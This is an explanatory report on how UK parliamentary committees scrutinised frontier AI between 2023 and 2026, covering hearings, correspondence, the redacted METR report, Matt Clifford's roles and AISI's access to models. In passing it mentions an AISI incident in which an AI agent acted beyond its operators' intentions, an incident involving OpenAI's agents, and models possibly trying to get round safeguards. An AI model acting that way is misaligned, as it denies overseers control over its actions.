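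In its first King's Speech, in July 2024, the Labour government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. There was still no such law when Narayan appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026 (the date given in UK Parliament's data listing). According to UK Parliament's transcript, he opened by saying that the government wanted people to adopt AI with trust, and that innovation and safety were too often treated as a trade-off. These remarks don't show whether a bill was coming. He gave evidence again in July, to the business committee, alongside two other ministers.

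By September Narayan was attending Cabinet under Andy Burnham, and the business committee's chair had written to ask about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That wording doesn't rule out a law, but it is weaker than the 2024 promise. He also said he looked forward to meeting the chair in October, but the government's witnesses on 13 October were all officials. By Byrne's account, they said the government was still undecided.

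The government first waited, then promised a law, then kept its options open, so the record doesn't show steady progress towards one. A quotation about legislation needs its date and the name of the government. Even then, it is evidence of what ministers were prepared to say that day, which may not be what they had decided.

### AISI in 2023 and 2026

Ian Hogarth gave evidence at the first hearing of the Lords inquiry into large language models, on 12 September 2023, as chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's forerunner. UK Parliament's transcript lists him on a panel with the head of the Alan Turing Institute, the policy chief of Stability AI, and Lawrence. His taskforce was still hiring. In a progress report published five days earlier, Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June, the department had only one frontier AI researcher working full time in a similar role.

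De Zoete represented a very different organisation in October 2026. By then AISI had published measurements of how fast models were improving and reported an incident of its own in which an AI agent did things its operators hadn't intended. The incident gives MPs a reason to question AISI about its own precautions as well as the companies'.

AISI's legal position has changed much less. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed to give the UK early or priority access to their models. More than three years later, the business committee found that AISI still depended on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee access before release or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

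The order of the panels affected how far the committee could test witnesses' claims. AISI gave evidence last, so members could ask its witness, De Zoete, about the companies' account of working with the institute. The former staff had no chance that afternoon to respond to the companies, who in turn had no chance to respond to De Zoete.

### How committees choose witnesses

Witnesses can give oral evidence only if the committee invites them. The political scientist Marc Geddes studied witnesses to Commons committees in the 2013–14 session and found that about three-quarters were men and that London was heavily over-represented. At the October 2026 hearing, all eight witnesses from outside government were men, and the only two women were officials.

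Committees also call some witnesses more than once. Lawrence gave evidence in September 2023 and April 2026, and Sherman spoke for Meta in November 2023 and October 2026. Repeat appearances help readers follow a position over time, but they leave less room for new witnesses. Some witnesses had previously worked in government. Booth-Smith, who spoke for Anthropic, had been Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street, where De Zoete had advised on AI.

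The archive contains little information about people who were considered as witnesses but didn't appear. Koopman (2026) reported in September, in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, that Jacob Coxon had been invited to give evidence to Parliament. Coxon is not on the witness list for 13 October, and the list gives no reason.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights shows how much a committee's remit and choice of witnesses can shape its findings. At one session it heard from two American professors: Ethan Mollick, known for studying how people use AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, known for arguing that nobody will be able to control it. At another, the witnesses were a researcher on responsible AI, a doctor who makes programmes about AI, and Birtwistle, the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director for law and policy.

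According to UK Parliament's summary, the joint committee's September 2026 report focused on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, citing examples such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. Nine weeks later the business committee, which had heard from frontier laboratories and their former staff, focused on access to models, containment and the power to stop a release. Both committees found that people harmed by AI struggle to get redress. Because they heard from such different witnesses, their agreement is better evidence of this problem than either report alone.

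Time is also short. On 13 October, each of the first two panels had four witnesses and about an hour, which left about 15 minutes per witness, including the questions. Members' knowledge varies, and in *Dramas at Westminster* (2020) Geddes described some committee members as specialists and others as learners or absentees. Membership changes too. Justin Madders, who asked the April questions behind the assurance footnote, had left the committee by the time it agreed the report.

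Companies mostly send policy staff. Three of the four company witnesses in October had "policy" in their job titles, and the fourth, Larter, is listed only as a senior director. Policy staff are the right people to ask whether their company would accept compulsory testing, because they can speak for it. But to find out whether a particular model tried to get round its safeguards, a committee needs to question someone who ran the tests, since policy staff will usually be repeating what researchers told them.

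## Letters, refusals and government replies

Committees also publish the letters they send and receive. They write directly to the person responsible, ask a few precise questions and usually set a deadline of a week or two, so the answers are often more specific than anything said at a hearing. In September 2026, for example, Byrne seems to have asked the minister, Narayan, about a letter on AI regulation he had supposedly sent to the Cabinet. Narayan replied that he "did not send a letter to my Cabinet colleagues on AI regulation last week", though he had published an article in the Times. His reply clearly denies sending a letter that week but doesn't rule out one sent at another time.

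Letters also record poor cooperation, which transcripts rarely show. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to De Zoete that AISI had left a July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The October transcript shows AISI answering questions but mentions neither problem.

Committees don't always publish letters in the order people wrote them. The Lords committee on large language models published its chair's letter of 12 December 2023 two days later, but did not publish a minister's letter of 8 December until 9 January, according to UK Parliament's listing. The date in a letter's title is therefore a better guide to the order of the correspondence than its publication date.

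### The unredacted METR report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI.

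Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR had the right to disclose the removals to readers. The report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers lacked much of what they needed to check those conclusions.

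Three letters followed:

- **27 November:** Byrne asked Anthropic for the full report, or for the missing material in some other form, and for the basis of each redaction. He set a deadline of 4 December.
- **4 December:** The reply Byrne received came from Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. She declined, because the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers.
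- **4 December, later:** Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason to keep material from the public doesn't stop a company from showing it to a committee.

Anthropic had not publicly answered the last letter by 5 December.

White's reason is a fairly strong one against publication. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could help every developer go faster, which is what worries the committee. It is a much weaker reason for refusing to let a few MPs read the material in private, unless Anthropic expects a leak. White did not say whether she objected to publication, private reading or both. According to Byrne's summary of her letter, she was worried about material "disclosed publicly", but she did not say that publication was her only concern. To meet his second request, Anthropic would have to say whether it objects to MPs seeing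 the evidence at all.

She also gave one general reason for all the redactions, although Byrne had asked for the basis of each. She did concede, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Anthropic had nothing to gain from this concession, and anyone who relies on METR's figures can now cite it.

MPs might not be able to conclude much from the full text. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The committee would probably need technical advisers to interpret it.

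### The power to demand people and papers

Byrne phrases his second letter as a polite request ("I would be grateful"), but the Commons gives its select committees a formal power to send for "persons, papers and records". If an invitation fails, a committee can vote to order someone to attend or hand over documents. If the person still refuses, the committee can report the matter to the House, which can ask its Committee of Privileges to investigate a possible contempt.

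Committees' power to demand evidence is limited even inside the UK. A Commons committee can't order MPs or peers to attend, so it could not have summoned Lord Booth-Smith, who spoke for Anthropic in October. It can't order ministers to produce government papers either, though the House as a whole can. Committees rarely issue orders, partly because most people accept an invitation and partly because a refusal would show how little the House can do to enforce them. The Commons last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned a non-member in the nineteenth century.

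In 2018 the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee obtained internal Facebook documents through luck and its power to demand evidence. It was investigating disinformation, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had repeatedly declined to appear. In November the committee learned that Ted Kramer was in London. His company, Six4Three, was suing Facebook in California and held internal Facebook documents that a court there had sealed. The committee ordered Kramer to hand them over, and an officer of the House took the order to his hotel. Kramer complied after being warned about fines and imprisonment. The committee published about 250 pages on 5 December.

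Kramer complied because he was in London with the documents. Facebook itself handed over nothing under the order, and Zuckerberg never appeared before the committee. Anthropic and METR are both based in California. A committee could order White to produce any copy she holds in the UK, but it couldn't enforce an order against the head office.

The power to summon witnesses can also fail when they live in Britain. Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, refused to appear before the same committee. In 2019 the Committee of Privileges found him in contempt and the House formally admonished him. Less than four months later he was in Downing Street as the Prime Minister's chief adviser. The Committee of Privileges later proposed a law making it a criminal offence to ignore a summons without a reasonable excuse. It confirmed the proposal in 2022 after a consultation, but ministers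 did not take it up.

For a company like Anthropic, the more likely harm from refusing is to its reputation. Its refusal and its reasons remain permanently on Parliament's website, and members can quote them to the company's next witness.

### Matt Clifford's two jobs

Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. On 2 September 2026, news came out that he was joining Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America and intended to keep the ARIA chair. ARIA was also an Anthropic customer, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

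In a House of Commons letter to Narayan two days later, Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough after a security incident involving OpenAI's agents. She also called Clifford's two roles "a clear conflict of interest". She wanted answers by 18 September.

A reply from the science minister arrived that day. McDonald (2026) answered about Clifford and wrote that Narayan would respond separately on AI safety. Narayan's 7 September statement on AI incidents was a general update, not a reply to her questions.

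| What Onwurah asked about Clifford | What McDonald answered |
|---|---|
| How had the government protected confidence in ARIA's independence? | Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. |
| What assessment did it make before agreeing? | Officials learned of the job on 31 July and assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for public board members. The department's interim top civil servant agreed safeguards in August. |
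| What would stop ARIA's commercial information reaching Anthropic? | Clifford must not use what he learned at ARIA to help Anthropic. |
| Could a conflict ever be too serious for withdrawal to solve? | No direct answer. |

By then Clifford had decided to leave. He told the government on 6 September that he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. McDonald let him stay as chair until 6 November under tighter rules. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying them, and it could not agree any partnership with Anthropic in that time. McDonald's letter doesn't mention ARIA's existing contract with the company.

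Byrne had also written, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked the business secretary six questions, including whether the government would publish its assessment of the conflict. McDonald's letter to Onwurah describes the assessment in a few sentences but doesn't include its text, so readers can see that officials thought the risk was manageable, but not why.

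Clifford resigned two days after Onwurah's letter, but the letter may not have been the cause, since the press was also covering the story and he presented the decision as his own. The letters show that the department had known about the job for almost five weeks when the committees wrote, and that it had approved the arrangement he then abandoned.

### Which companies refused to let AISI test their models?

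Clifford was speaking for the government when he appeared before the Commons science committee in November 2023. He already chaired ARIA but did not yet work for an AI company. At Q659 in the transcript, he described "a landmark agreement" from the Bletchley Park summit the week before. He said nine leading developers had agreed to work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before releasing them.

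He said this mattered because companies lacked the knowledge to test for some national security risks, and competition would tempt them to cut testing short. At Q664 he added that governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it. For a model that anyone can download, that means the full model.

But he described the agreement as one with governments in general, so a company that let only the American government test a model could claim to have kept its word. The agreement also set no penalty for refusing.

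Six months later, in its final report on the governance of AI, dated 28 May 2024, the science committee raised concerns that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and to give the developer's reasons. The public evidence for the concern was mainly journalism. In April Politico had reported, relying partly on unnamed sources, that Google DeepMind had given AISI some early access but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Such evidence was a good reason to ask the government for the facts, but weaker support for stating them as settled.

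A general election then delayed the government's response, HC 591. It was published on 10 January 2025, according to UK Parliament, more than seven months after the report. By then, AISI and its American counterpart had published results from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. This was progress on access, but the results did not identify who had refused it earlier, and no minister is known to have published a list.

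A year later an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each given AISI access to their newest models before release, as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. This policy leaves announcements mostly to the companies, which have far more reason to publicise cooperation than refusal.

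Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in the UK that only the US would review frontier models in future.

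The government's position barely changed. In December a Foreign Office minister told an MP that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*). That can be true even though AISI missed Mythos 5.1, because the minister didn't say AISI tests all such models. Both ministers' answers are replies to written questions from individual MPs. Parliament keeps these on a separate site from committee papers, so anyone tracking a recommendation needs to search there too.

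### How often governments accept recommendations

*Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013), by the University College London political scientists Meghan Benton and Meg Russell, is the best-known count of how often committee recommendations succeed. It covers recommendations made by seven Commons committees between 1997 and 2010. Governments accepted about 40% at least in part, and a similar share were implemented. Recommendations for minor changes succeeded more often than those for major ones, though about a third of those calling for significant change succeeded.

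Those figures are higher than many people would guess, but they measure influence poorly. A committee can raise its acceptance rate by recommending what ministers already plan to do, and a government can accept a recommendation and then do little about it. The period studied also ended before the Commons began electing its committee chairs in 2010 and before ChatGPT was released, so the 40% is only a rough guide to AI policy now.

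The count also leaves out influence that doesn't come through recommendations. Benton and Russell identified several other routes from interviews, including gathering evidence, exposing mistakes and making officials think about how they would defend a decision in public. A count of recommendations would omit the Clifford letters, even if they helped to end the arrangement.

Some ideas succeed too late for a government response to record them. In 2018 the Lords AI committee suggested a global summit on the ethical use of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) note in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the idea "eventually came to pass" at Bletchley Park in 2023. But there is little evidence that the peers caused it. Clifford told MPs that the government held the summit because investment in AI was rising fast and models had capabilities that surprised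 their creators. The summit was mostly about the safety of frontier models, while the 2018 committee had thought superintelligence a distraction from more mundane problems.

The same difficulty will arise with the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report of 14 September 2026, which called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The report drew on more than 70 submissions and ten hearings. The committee argued that developers can too easily pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often smaller and less able to prevent harm. The government had two months to respond. If the government introduces a bill, the committee can claim some credit, but Labour had promised legislation two years before the report. A better test of its influence would be whether the bill moves liability back towards developers,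 because that proposal is much more specific.

Byrne has already made a claim of this kind. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham set out four principles at the Liaison Committee: human control of AI at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good while keeping powerful models from bad actors. Byrne told him that they "echo a lot of the principles" in *Guardrails for growth*, published 12 days earlier, according to the transcript Byrne posted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

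The two lists do overlap, especially on incident reporting and independent checks. But Burnham gave a different account of where they came from, crediting AISI, other leaders and his own talks with the laboratories, including Anthropic. He had also promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. The committee had questioned AISI and the laboratories too, so the lists may be alike because both drew on the same sources. Byrne also has an interest in claiming credit, because he chairs the committee that wrote the report.

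Byrne also raised the METR redactions in the same exchange, but he described the missing evidence as covering how Anthropic uses AI "to keep AI safe". METR had studied how AI speeds up research, so his question needs a correction when quoted.

Two related letters are on the government's website, GOV.UK. In the first, dated 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham quoted this warning to the MPs. The government published the second, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026), on the evening of the hearing.
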